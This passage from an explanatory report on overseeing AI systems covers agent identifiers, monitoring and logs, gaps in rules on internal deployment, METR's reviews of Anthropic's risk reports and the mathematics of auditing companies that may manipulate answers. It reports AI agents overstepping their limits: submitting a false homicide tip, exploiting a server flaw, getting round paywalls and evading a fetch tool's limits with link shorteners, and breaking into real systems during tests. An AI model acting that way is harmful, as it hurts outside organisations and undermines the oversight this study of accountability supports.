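| Agent identifier | The website or person dealing with the agent | That an agent is acting, and perhaps whose | During the interaction |
| Real-time monitoring | Usually the company that built or runs the agent | That an action looks dangerous or breaks a rule | Before or during the action |
| Activity log | Whoever keeps the log, and anyone they share it with | The sequence of instructions, actions and results | Afterwards |

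Only the identifier gives information directly to the affected party. Monitoring and logs give information to the company, and outsiders benefit only if the company shares what it finds, either by choice or because a law requires it.

All three measures are easier to apply when one company runs the agent on its own servers. Someone who runs an openly available model on their own computer can remove the identifier and keep no log. Chan and colleagues therefore consider whether other businesses that agents depend on, such as cloud computing providers, could do some of the monitoring. They also discuss the drawbacks. The log of an agent that handles someone's email and shopping is a detailed record of that person's life, and asking a few large companies to monitor everyone's agents would give those companies more power.

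Developers have adopted identifiers unevenly. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its web requests, so a website can verify that they come from OpenAI's product, although the signature does not reveal the user or the task. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that most do not tell third parties by default that they are AI. Websites can block or charge agents they recognise, which gives developers a reason to leave identifiers out. A voluntary standard may therefore put companies that follow it at a disadvantage.

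Monitoring also protects the developer, which gives companies more reason to adopt it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human, but it does not alert anyone outside the company.

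### One form in three sets of records

Suppose a market research firm uses an agent to gather information from city websites. A developer supplies the model, and the firm, as the deployer, writes the instructions and runs the agent. On one site, the agent fills in a form and falsely reports a dangerous building. The developer, the firm and the city now each have records of the same event.

| Organisation | What it probably has | What it probably lacks |
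|---|---|---|
| Developer | The text sent to the model, its replies and its requests to use tools | The firm's purpose, and what the city did with the report |
| Deployer | Its own instructions, the agent's log and the page confirming submission | A reason to look at any of them |
| City | The text of the report, the time, and the internet address that sent it | Any sign that a model wrote the report, or who ran it |

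The city has evidence of the harm, but the evidence of what caused it is held by the developer and deployer. An inspector who finds a sound building knows that the report was false, but the city's record would look much the same whether an AI agent or a prankster had sent the report. Like the observer at the terminals of Kalman's circuit, the inspector cannot see what happened inside the system.

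If the agent's identifier included a shared reference number, the city could quote it to the developer, whose staff could find the right log in minutes. Without one, the city must suspect that an agent was involved, guess which company to ask, and hope that someone there can match the report to a log by its time and wording.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

Something similar happened on 18 July 2026. Anthropic had set one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Claude filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

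According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates the notification to 7 October, 81 days after the tip and two days before Anthropic published its account. The police then found the tip in the website's records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them. The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

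Anthropic was both developer and deployer, so it held two of the three sets of records. The third was on the police website throughout those 81 days, but the police had no reason to open a message marked as spam or to suspect an AI company. The spam label prevented harm but also made discovery less likely. If the tip had got through, detectives might have spent time on it and still not learned where it came from.

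Each measure that Chan and colleagues assessed could have helped at a different point. An identifier would have let the website reject the form or record that an AI agent had sent it. A monitor trained to recognise submissions to the police could have blocked the form. A log would not have prevented the submission, but Anthropic could have found the tip as soon as somebody checked it.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. The company sorted the cases into four categories, in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged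 to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It withheld the organisations' names and some details of each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is a reasonable way to protect them, but readers mostly have to accept the company's judgement of the impact. Philadelphia is an exception because the police made their own statement. They confirmed that the tip had reached nobody, but their statement also showed that the people affected took the matter more seriously than "minimal" might suggest.

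### Logs that nobody had searched

A company can hold a record of an incident without knowing that the incident happened, as Anthropic learned in July 2026. After OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, Anthropic checked the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Based on their instructions, the models had believed they were in a simulation.

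The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had relied on an AI agent to search quickly, and the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the missed transcripts in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the evaluation non-profit, and found a fourth incident, from January.

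Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others "of similar or worse severity". That wording did not rule out less severe cases. The Philadelphia tip, which Anthropic later classed as much less severe, was already more than seven weeks old.

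The January incident is good evidence for the value of outside access, because preparing the records for METR exposed a gap in the company's own search before METR had read anything. The wider search is more reassuring than the first, but it relied on Claude to judge the conduct of Claude models. Outsiders would need their own sample of the transcripts to estimate how often the search missed something.

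An overseer who runs an agent gets its logs without asking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The institute reported on 4 August 2026 that in 9 of 43 runs the model had gone beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October. The rate of about 21 per cent is not an estimate of how often the model does such things in ordinary use, where the task is rarely hacking and the safeguards are on.

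Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This protects other people's websites, but tests on an imitation of the web provide weaker evidence of what an agent will do on the real one. Recent models often suspect they are being tested, which also makes test results a weaker guide to how they behave in ordinary use, as METR (2026) warned in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

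### Systems that only their developer uses

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own AI system inside the company, whether or not the public can use it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which describes the company's position on 15 July, covers Model 2, a system that was unavailable to the public and slightly more capable overall than any the company had released.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why AI systems used inside companies need separate attention. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They may also let a system read private code, change experimental software or start training runs. The risks can therefore differ from those of a public product built on the same model. When a company uses its best model to help build the next one, decisions that outsiders cannot see also affect what the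 public later receives.

A comparison of the EU's AI Act and its code of practice with two American state laws and a proposed federal law found three gaps. One is uncertainty about what the rules cover. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally", but does not define "extensively". The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would prohibit the deployment of noncompliant systems. But it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so a developer could use a dangerous system internally for years without triggering the prohibition.

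The rules also work poorly for gradual change. Suppose a company assesses a system in January, then spends February training it further on the company's code and connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be able to do far more, but if the company classes each change as minor, it does not have to update its assessment. Inspectors of YouTube's recommender faced the same problem, but it is harder here because no user would notice the change.

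The most important gap in observability is that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist. Outsiders cannot see these systems, which generate none of the complaints, press coverage and research that public products do. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator may have the power to demand a company's code and data but must first know that the company has a system worth asking about. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to register with the state, which identifies the companies but not their internal systems.

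Kwon and Casper cite nuclear power to show that secrecy need not prevent oversight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear plants and gives them real-time access to monitoring data. Similarly, drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration detailed plans before they test a drug on people. In both industries, regulators see confidential information well before anything reaches the public.

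The comparison with nuclear inspectors is more persuasive about access than about measurement. A nuclear inspector can compare pressure and radiation readings with established limits, but AI has no equivalent. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control. An inspector inside an AI company would see much more than outsiders do, but might still struggle to decide whether the company was operating safely.

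Kwon and Casper discuss three possible remedies rather than recommending just one. A law could cover any internal system that does important work or has access to sensitive infrastructure, but regulators would depend on companies to report which systems do. A threshold based on computing power would be easier to check but might miss a dangerous system or cover a harmless one. Requiring companies to keep auditable logs of changes would help regulators track systems that change gradually, provided that they had staff who could interpret the logs. Kwon and Casper analyze legal texts, so their findings show what companies could avoid reporting, not what they have hidden.

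### Duties to log, report and disclose

Several laws now require AI companies to keep records or report to a regulator, though they began to apply at different times.

| Rules | Date of application | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 in the original Act; in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Record events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months |
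| AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Document the model; for the most powerful models, assess risks and report serious incidents |
| General-purpose AI code of practice | Published 10 July 2025; applies to companies that sign it | Publish no secrets, but give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, model reports and incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; send the state quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

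The AI Act's logging duty applies to uses the law classes as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. An agent that browses random websites would not normally qualify. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. It would have covered the 81 days in Philadelphia, but a company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the record of the January intrusion before anyone found it in August.

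None of these reporting rules seems to have required Anthropic to tell the Philadelphia police about the tip. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk, and a form in a spam folder is far less serious. Even when an incident qualifies, the report goes to a regulator, not to the people affected. For smaller incidents, which are likely to be much more common, the owners of affected websites still depend on the developer's goodwill.

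The rules on internal deployment go further than those on agents but give regulators little they can check. SB 53 requires summaries of internal risk assessments but not the underlying test results, and it provides no independent way to verify the summaries. Kwon and Casper argue that the EU's AI Act would cover most internal use of a general-purpose model, because a company usually has to build the model into a larger system before using it. But the code ties its detailed model reports to a model's release on the market, so for a purely internal model, the regulator mainly receives a high-level description of the company's safety procedures, plus reports of serious incidents.

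SB 53 also protects certain employees who report dangers. An employee can reveal something the company left out of its summary, which no reporting template can do. But the employee must first notice the problem, understand its importance and be willing to risk their career.

Much therefore depends on the frameworks that companies write for themselves. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised Anthropic for creating a separate "frontier compliance framework" that was weaker than its main safety policy and contained no binding provisions on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a fair reason in such a fast-changing field, but a regulator that holds a company to its own framework can enforce only what the company put in it.

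### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and has asked METR to review parts of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's argument in the August 2026 report that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

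The METR team saw only the internal version of the report, without the wider access that Anthropic later gave METR, and described its review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments but did not alter its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. Jurkovic and colleagues attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If the models are safe mostly because they are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the argument for low risk weakens as models become more capable.

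The public version of the risk report left out examples that the METR team could read. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons to withhold them, since describing what monitors miss could help someone evade monitoring. But the omission made the company look better, and readers would not have known this without an outsider who had seen both versions.

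METR has also disagreed with Anthropic more openly. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development.

For the corresponding part of the August report, METR had much greater access, including a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. These terms are better than a veto because readers at least learn that something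 important is missing.

The October and November reviews cover different risks, so they do not show that greater access leads to harsher conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic and three other companies (Google, Meta and OpenAI) used internally. All four took part voluntarily, and a voluntary assessment can provide no information about a company that declines.

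### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the idea immediately.

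Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun such an arrangement. It gave six METR staff company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

Embedded evaluators can notice that a team has stopped reading its monitoring alerts, or ask to see the log that a reassuring statement is based on, while someone who only reviews documents cannot. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an audit, which judges a system's outcomes and usually happens after its release, from assurance, which also examines how people build and run the system throughout its life. Embedded evaluators are better placed to provide assurance, which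 is especially useful for internal systems because outsiders cannot see their outcomes.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR cannot do this job. It cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw. Gyges also considers METR too small and objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

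The published reviews weaken the charge of dependence, because METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and again in October, when the company could have vetoed the review. The objection about authority is stronger. A bank supervisor or nuclear inspector works for the state, and the company cannot choose someone else or end the visit. METR's staff are inside Anthropic at its invitation, which is the "independence by permission" that Michael Wagner criticised in Meta's election research. Six people cannot read 481 million transcripts, so they too will depend on automated searches and on the company's help in finding what matters.

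Amodei went further in November, outlining a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Making embedded evaluators compulsory would answer part of Gyges's objection, since a company could no longer end the arrangement when it became uncomfortable.

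David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. The charge deserves attention whenever a leading company drafts the law for its own market, because the company may leave out the rules it would find hardest to meet. Large developers can also afford risk assessments and office space for inspectors more easily than a new competitor can.

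The charge is less convincing against the evaluators, since they would expose the leading companies' conduct as well as their competitors'. Much depends on who chooses and pays them. If each company could pick its own evaluator from a few organisations that need its goodwill, Sacks would have a point. The companies would have much less control over what outsiders learned if a public body appointed the evaluators, paid them from a levy on the industry and gave them the right to publish. A size threshold, like the one that limits the DSA's strictest rules to very large platforms, could spare smaller developers most of the cost.

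## What an outside observer can and cannot verify

Even an evaluator working inside an AI company relies mostly on records that the company made. Computer scientists have formally studied what an auditor can prove when the audited party supplies the evidence. Most of their work concerns yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, because these are easy to analyse mathematically, but the reasoning also applies to feeds, chatbots and research databases. Many of the results show what an auditor cannot prove, but they are still useful to an overseer because each depends on conditions that a law or a better-designed audit can change.

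### Missing records

Suppose a platform's API omits 2 per cent of posts, and a researcher has independently collected 150 posts from volunteers' screens. If the omissions are random, each collected post has a 98 per cent chance of being in the API. The chance that at least one is missing is

$$
1-0.98^{150}\approx 0.95.
$$

If all 150 posts turn up, the researcher can conclude with about 95 per cent confidence that the API omits less than 2 per cent of posts. The researcher would need about 3,000 posts to rule out an omission rate of 0.1 per cent with the same confidence, and no sample can show that nothing is missing.

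This calculation fails if the platform omits posts selectively. Suppose the missing 2 per cent are all self-harm videos that the platform showed to teenagers, while the volunteers are adults who never receive them. Every post in the researcher's sample will then be in the API, however large the sample is. The chance of detecting an omission depends on the share of omitted posts among those that could have entered the sample. If that share is 0.1 per cent, a sample of 150 posts has only a 14 per cent chance of including an omitted post.

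A platform can also decide what to omit by watching what its overseer searches for. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Japanese regulators who searched Meta's Ad Library for scam advertisements. Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the scam ads it found. Removing those ads was welcome, but it meant that the regulators' searches no longer fairly reflected how many scams were running.

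The paper also gives a formula for an auditor's chance of catching a company that alters its answers. The company alters $m$ of $n$ answers, the auditor already knows the right answer to $k$ of the questions, and $q$ is the probability that the company cannot tell such a check from an ordinary question:

$$
P(\text{detection})=1-\left(1-\frac{qm}{n}\right)^k
$$

With 2 per cent of answers altered, 150 checks and $q=1$, the probability of detecting at least one altered answer is 95 per cent, as before. If the company recognises nine checks in ten, $q=0.1$ and the probability falls to 26 per cent. The auditor would need 1,500 checks to return it to 95 per cent. If the company recognises every check, the auditor cannot detect the alterations however many it runs.

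Sometimes an overseer knows that records are missing but not what they contain. The AI Observatory found that a work-focused filter would remove 48 per cent of its chatbot conversations. Suppose a company hides the same share of its own conversations and truthfully reports that 30 per cent of the visible ones concern work. The visible work conversations make up $0.52\times0.30=15.6$ per cent of the total. The true share of work conversations therefore lies between 15.6 per cent, if none of the hidden conversations concern work, and $15.6+48=63.6$ per cent, if all of them do.

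The range is 48 percentage points wide, the same as the hidden share, however many visible conversations the company publishes. More readings of the same kind do not help, as with the speedometer in Kalman's test. Knowing why the conversations are missing would help a great deal. If a reliable filter had removed only conversations unrelated to work, the answer would be 15.6 per cent.

A random sample of the hidden conversations would help too. If an independent reviewer read 400 such conversations and found that 10 per cent concerned work, the estimate for all conversations would be $0.156+0.48\times0.10=0.204$, or 20.4 per cent, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points.

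### What one explanation can prove

Companies also offer explanations as evidence, such as Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" notes. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) examines whether such explanations can assure users that a company is not discriminating against them. It compares the company to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away because of skin colour but blames the person's white shoes. The shoes are white, but the person cannot check whether the bouncer would have admitted them in black ones.

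The formal version divides the facts about a person into legitimate ones and those the company does not want to admit using, such as sex or age. The user sends these facts to a remote system and receives a decision with an explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan assume, in the user's favour, that the company always gives an explanation, and that the explanation is true of the user and fits the decision. Even then, a single explanation cannot rule out discrimination. For any one yes-or-no decision, half of all possible rules based only on legitimate facts would have produced the same answer, so the company can always give an innocent reason.

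Users can expose a false reason for a decision by comparing cases. For example, if a club turns someone away for wearing white shoes but admits another person in white shoes who differs only in skin colour, the shoes were not the real reason. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a discriminatory system always produces at least one such contradictory pair and that a legitimate system never does. However, in the worst case testers would have to try every possible input to find a pair.

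One paper reports a test of how hard the search might be in practice, using 30 small neural networks trained to predict credit risk from the records of 1,000 German bank customers. Swapping age, employment, foreigner status, and sex and personal status together between customers changed 4.25 per cent of predictions, while swapping only sex and personal status changed 0.27 per cent. At those rates, a tester would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second for a 99.9 per cent chance of finding a contradiction. (The paper gives the confidence level as 99 per cent, but its numbers match 99.9.) A company can make contradictions harder to find by limiting how many queries each user may send.

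Explanations are useful as evidence about a whole system only when someone can compare many of them alongside the facts of each case. The DSA's public database of statements of reasons does not allow this, because it leaves out the posts that were moderated.

### Changes after the audit

An audit can be accurate on the day and misleading a month later. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, considered a regulator that wants to measure how differently a company's model $h$ treats two groups, $A$ and $B$:

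$$
\mu(h)=P(\text{approval}\mid A)-P(\text{approval}\mid B)
$$

The regulator sends the company a set of cases $S$, receives the decisions and calculates an estimate $\hat\mu$. Afterwards the company may switch to another model, provided that it gives the same answers on $S$, since the regulator could easily repeat those questions. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays within a chosen error $\varepsilon$ for every model that the company could switch to:

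$$
\max_{h'\text{ agreeing with }h\text{ on }S}|\mu(h')-\hat\mu|\le\varepsilon
$$

Random sampling does not guarantee this. Suppose group $A$ has 200 applicants and the auditor asks about 100 of them, chosen at random. The company approves 50, so the auditor estimates a 50 per cent approval rate. The company must keep to those 100 answers, but if its model can fit any pattern of decisions, it can still approve or reject any of the other 100 applicants. The overall rate could later be anything from 25 per cent (50 of 200) to 75 per cent (150 of 200). The unexamined applicants have the same effect as the hidden conversations.

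The auditor can do better if it knows what family of models the company uses, because answers about some people then restrict the possible answers about others. For a simple linear model with $d$ inputs, under favourable conditions, the number of questions needed grows roughly as $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. With 10 inputs and an error of one percentage point, that is about 46 questions before constant factors. Random sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$, or 10,000 questions, just to estimate the gap at the time of the audit. Yan and Zhang found the best possible strategy for choosing questions, but computing it is intractable, so they also designed a practical approximation.

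Large modern models mostly remove this advantage. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) that if a model can fit any data, no strategy for choosing questions beats random sampling. In their experiments on common types of model, more flexible models were also harder to audit robustly.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much room a finite audit leaves. Let $N$ be the number of decisions that a company could reverse to widen the gap between two groups, $B$ the number of cases the auditor can check, and $s$ the size of the larger group. However well the auditor chooses, a company able to change any unchecked decision can widen the gap by at least

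$$
\frac{N-B}{s}.
$$

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, with 600 approvals in the favoured group and 500 in the other, a gap of 10 percentage points. The 400 refusals in the first group and the 500 approvals in the second give $N=900$. If an auditor checks 300 of those cases, the other 600 could still widen the gap by up to $600/1000$, or 60 percentage points.

This is a worst case, because it assumes a company that wants the widest possible gap and can change each decision separately. In the paper's experiments with real types of model, the possible change was smaller than the theoretical figure but never zero. The result also applies to a single audit. An auditor who returns unannounced with new cases can observe the new model, which supports Rieder and Hofmann's preference for continuous observation over one-off inspection.

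Companies may also worry that thousands of audit questions would let someone copy their model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes questions that each include one person from every protected group. The auditor learns about differences between groups but never sees the model's decision about any individual, which makes the model harder to copy.

### Checking a company's answers against another source

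Yan and Zhang assume that the company answers consistently. But a company could answer an auditor consistently and still give ordinary users different answers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) shows that an auditor who has only the company's audit API cannot detect this. If the API's answers meet the legal standard, a deceptive company looks exactly like a fair one, however many questions the auditor asks.

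One paper proposes comparing a company's API with a source that the company does not control or cannot easily tailor to the auditor, such as the pages that ordinary users see. The two sources need not match perfectly. Suppose a hiring tool's API has a field for gender, but its public application form asks only for a name. The auditor can guess gender from first names, which was right 94.2 per cent of the time in the paper's test. Even if the company is honest, 127 comparisons would produce about seven mismatches, so the auditor suspects manipulation only if there are clearly more.

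The test used a standard income dataset to simulate a company changing 32 per cent of the API's unfavourable answers about women. With 127 comparisons out of a budget of 750 queries, the auditor had a 70 per cent chance of detecting the changes. The method works only if the auditor independently measures the error rate of its name-matching. If the company supplied that figure, it could exaggerate the expected errors to make its own changes look like noise.

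A mismatch between two sources of a platform's data gives an overseer good reason to demand an explanation, but it does not prove deceit. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues go too far when they argue that, where an API should return exactly what a social network's website shows, any discrepancy "would immediately signal an intentional manipulation". Bekavac and Mayer found large gaps that came partly from follower cutoffs and deleted posts. Scraped data can be misleading too. *Should we trust web-scraped data?* (2023) compared scraped answers from a question-and-answer site with the operator's complete records for two weeks in June 2023. The scraped answers were longer and had much better ratings, perhaps because moderators or authors had quickly removed the poor ones.

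An auditor can also test a company on cases whose correct answers the auditor already knows. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies an auditor with a private collection of such cases. If the company gets too many of them wrong, the auditor has reason to suspect that the company has altered its answers. The collection must stay private because a company that knew the cases could make sure to answer them correctly.

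An auditor can also hide which questions it is asking. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues calculate that in an audit of 400 cases, divided equally between two groups, a company could hide a one-point disparity by changing two answers. Under their 2026 protocol, the company must answer a much larger set of cases, and cryptography lets the auditor retrieve the answers it wants without revealing which ones. To be confident of passing, a dishonest company would have to falsify many more answers, which would make it easier to catch. The protocol adds little computation, but it requires a regulator that can make the company take part, and the auditor must still know some correct answers from another source.

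None of these defences helps if the auditor measures the wrong thing. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) studies platforms that improve a published safety score without reducing the harm it is meant to track, by switching between items that are equally harmful but score differently. The paper proposes grouping equally harmful items and giving every item the highest score in its group. This removes the incentive to switch within a group but depends on the auditor grouping the items correctly, and the paper describes it as only one step towards a sound audit.

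### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

All these audits rely only on asking the model questions and reading its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors often need more access than this, and distinguishes four kinds. The last column of the table below applies them to a chatbot that teenagers use.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Possible use |
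|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Send messages about self-harm and judge the replies |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | See how close the model came to a harmful reply it did not give |
| White-box | The whole model, including the ability to train it further | Calculate which messages are most likely to defeat its safeguards |
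| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, deployment details and internal test results | Find out what the company's own tests on self-harm showed |

One argument against relying on black-box access is that there are far too many possible inputs to test. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they may miss a failure that only an unusual phrase triggers. With white-box access, they can calculate how small changes to an input affect the output and use this to search for failures much more efficiently. They can also train the model further on a few examples, which sometimes brings back harmful abilities that safety training had only suppressed.

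White-box access can provide some evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who suspects that a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. The auditor can find cases of flattery by reading replies, but cannot rule it out that way. If the model's internal state contained no trace of whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be much better evidence that the model did not adapt its answers in this way. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading internal states are still imperfect, so an auditor could miss a trace.

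A practising algorithm auditor replied within weeks in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). The post argues that an audit should establish whether a system harms people, and that engineers should find out why. It adds that an auditor who also sold repairs would have a conflict of interest. It also rejects the claim that black-box auditors must guess at inputs, because this auditor uses all the available historical data on how systems treated real people.

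The reply is persuasive for a lending or hiring system with years of recorded decisions, but weaker for a new AI model, whose most serious failures may not have happened yet. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because a complete record of how a company's system treated real people gives an auditor much more than the ability to send the system questions. Such a record resembles the deployment information that Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, and an auditor who gets it from the company must still ask whether it is complete.

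Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it is relatively cheap, does not expose the company's code, works on different kinds of models and produces evidence that clearly comes from the system itself. They acknowledge that it is not always enough, since it cannot show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

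To decide how much more an auditor needs, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. The researcher's finding that all 150 posts were in the API is enough for the company to pass if the law presumes that the API is complete, but not if the company has to prove that it omits less than 1 per cent of posts. Lawmakers have to choose which side bears the risk of that uncertainty, because the choice is not a statistical one.

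Later work mostly agrees that black-box access has limits. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that black-box results depend on how well evaluators draw out a model's abilities, so a test that finds no dangerous capabilities may reflect a weak attempt. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders' access to the most advanced systems is often limited to black-box queries and still depends on the developer's discretion. Outside-the-box access can change an auditor's conclusions, as it did when METR read examples that Anthropic had left out of its public risk report.

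### Audits that keep the data private

Companies have good reasons not to hand over models or user data, but auditors can test this material without being able to copy it. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) uses Casper and colleagues' term "de facto white-box" access to mean that an auditor can run any analysis on a model without taking its parameters away.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two trials of software from the non-profit OpenMined. One, in 2023, involved the French video site Dailymotion and was organised by the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups that works against extremist content online. Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers invented data to use while writing their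 code. The researchers asked whether the site's recommendation system favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion reviewed the question and the code, then allowed the code to run on the real data. Without seeing the underlying records, the researchers found no disproportionate promotion of highly suggestive videos.

The second trial involved Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the UK AI Security Institute). It used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden and can certify which program it has run. Anthropic supplied a model, GPT-2, and the institute supplied biology questions. Neither side could see the other's material, although Anthropic could read the institute's testing code. The evaluation took less than two hours once everything was in place. The model and the questions were already public, so the trial tested the procedure without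 risking real secrets.

In each case the company could refuse. Dailymotion could reject any question, and Anthropic and the institute each had to approve every computation. Beers and Toner recognise the problem and suggest that legislation could require companies to answer important questions. The DSA's vetted-researcher route already gives a regulator part of the decision about access.

*The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) claims that the remaining barriers to this kind of access are "institutional rather than technical". The trials support this claim as far as a company's power to refuse is concerned, but the paper examined platforms' policies and documents, not the technology. Beers and Toner expect running the largest models in an enclave to take significant engineering work. An enclave's certificate also shows only which code ran, not whether the company loaded the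 model its customers use or deleted some of its records beforehand. OpenMined hopes to add checks for both, but neither trial included them.

Other cryptographic methods let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. As Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues point out, these too generally require the company's cooperation. They can also take a lot of computing power.

### Compliance data and comparisons

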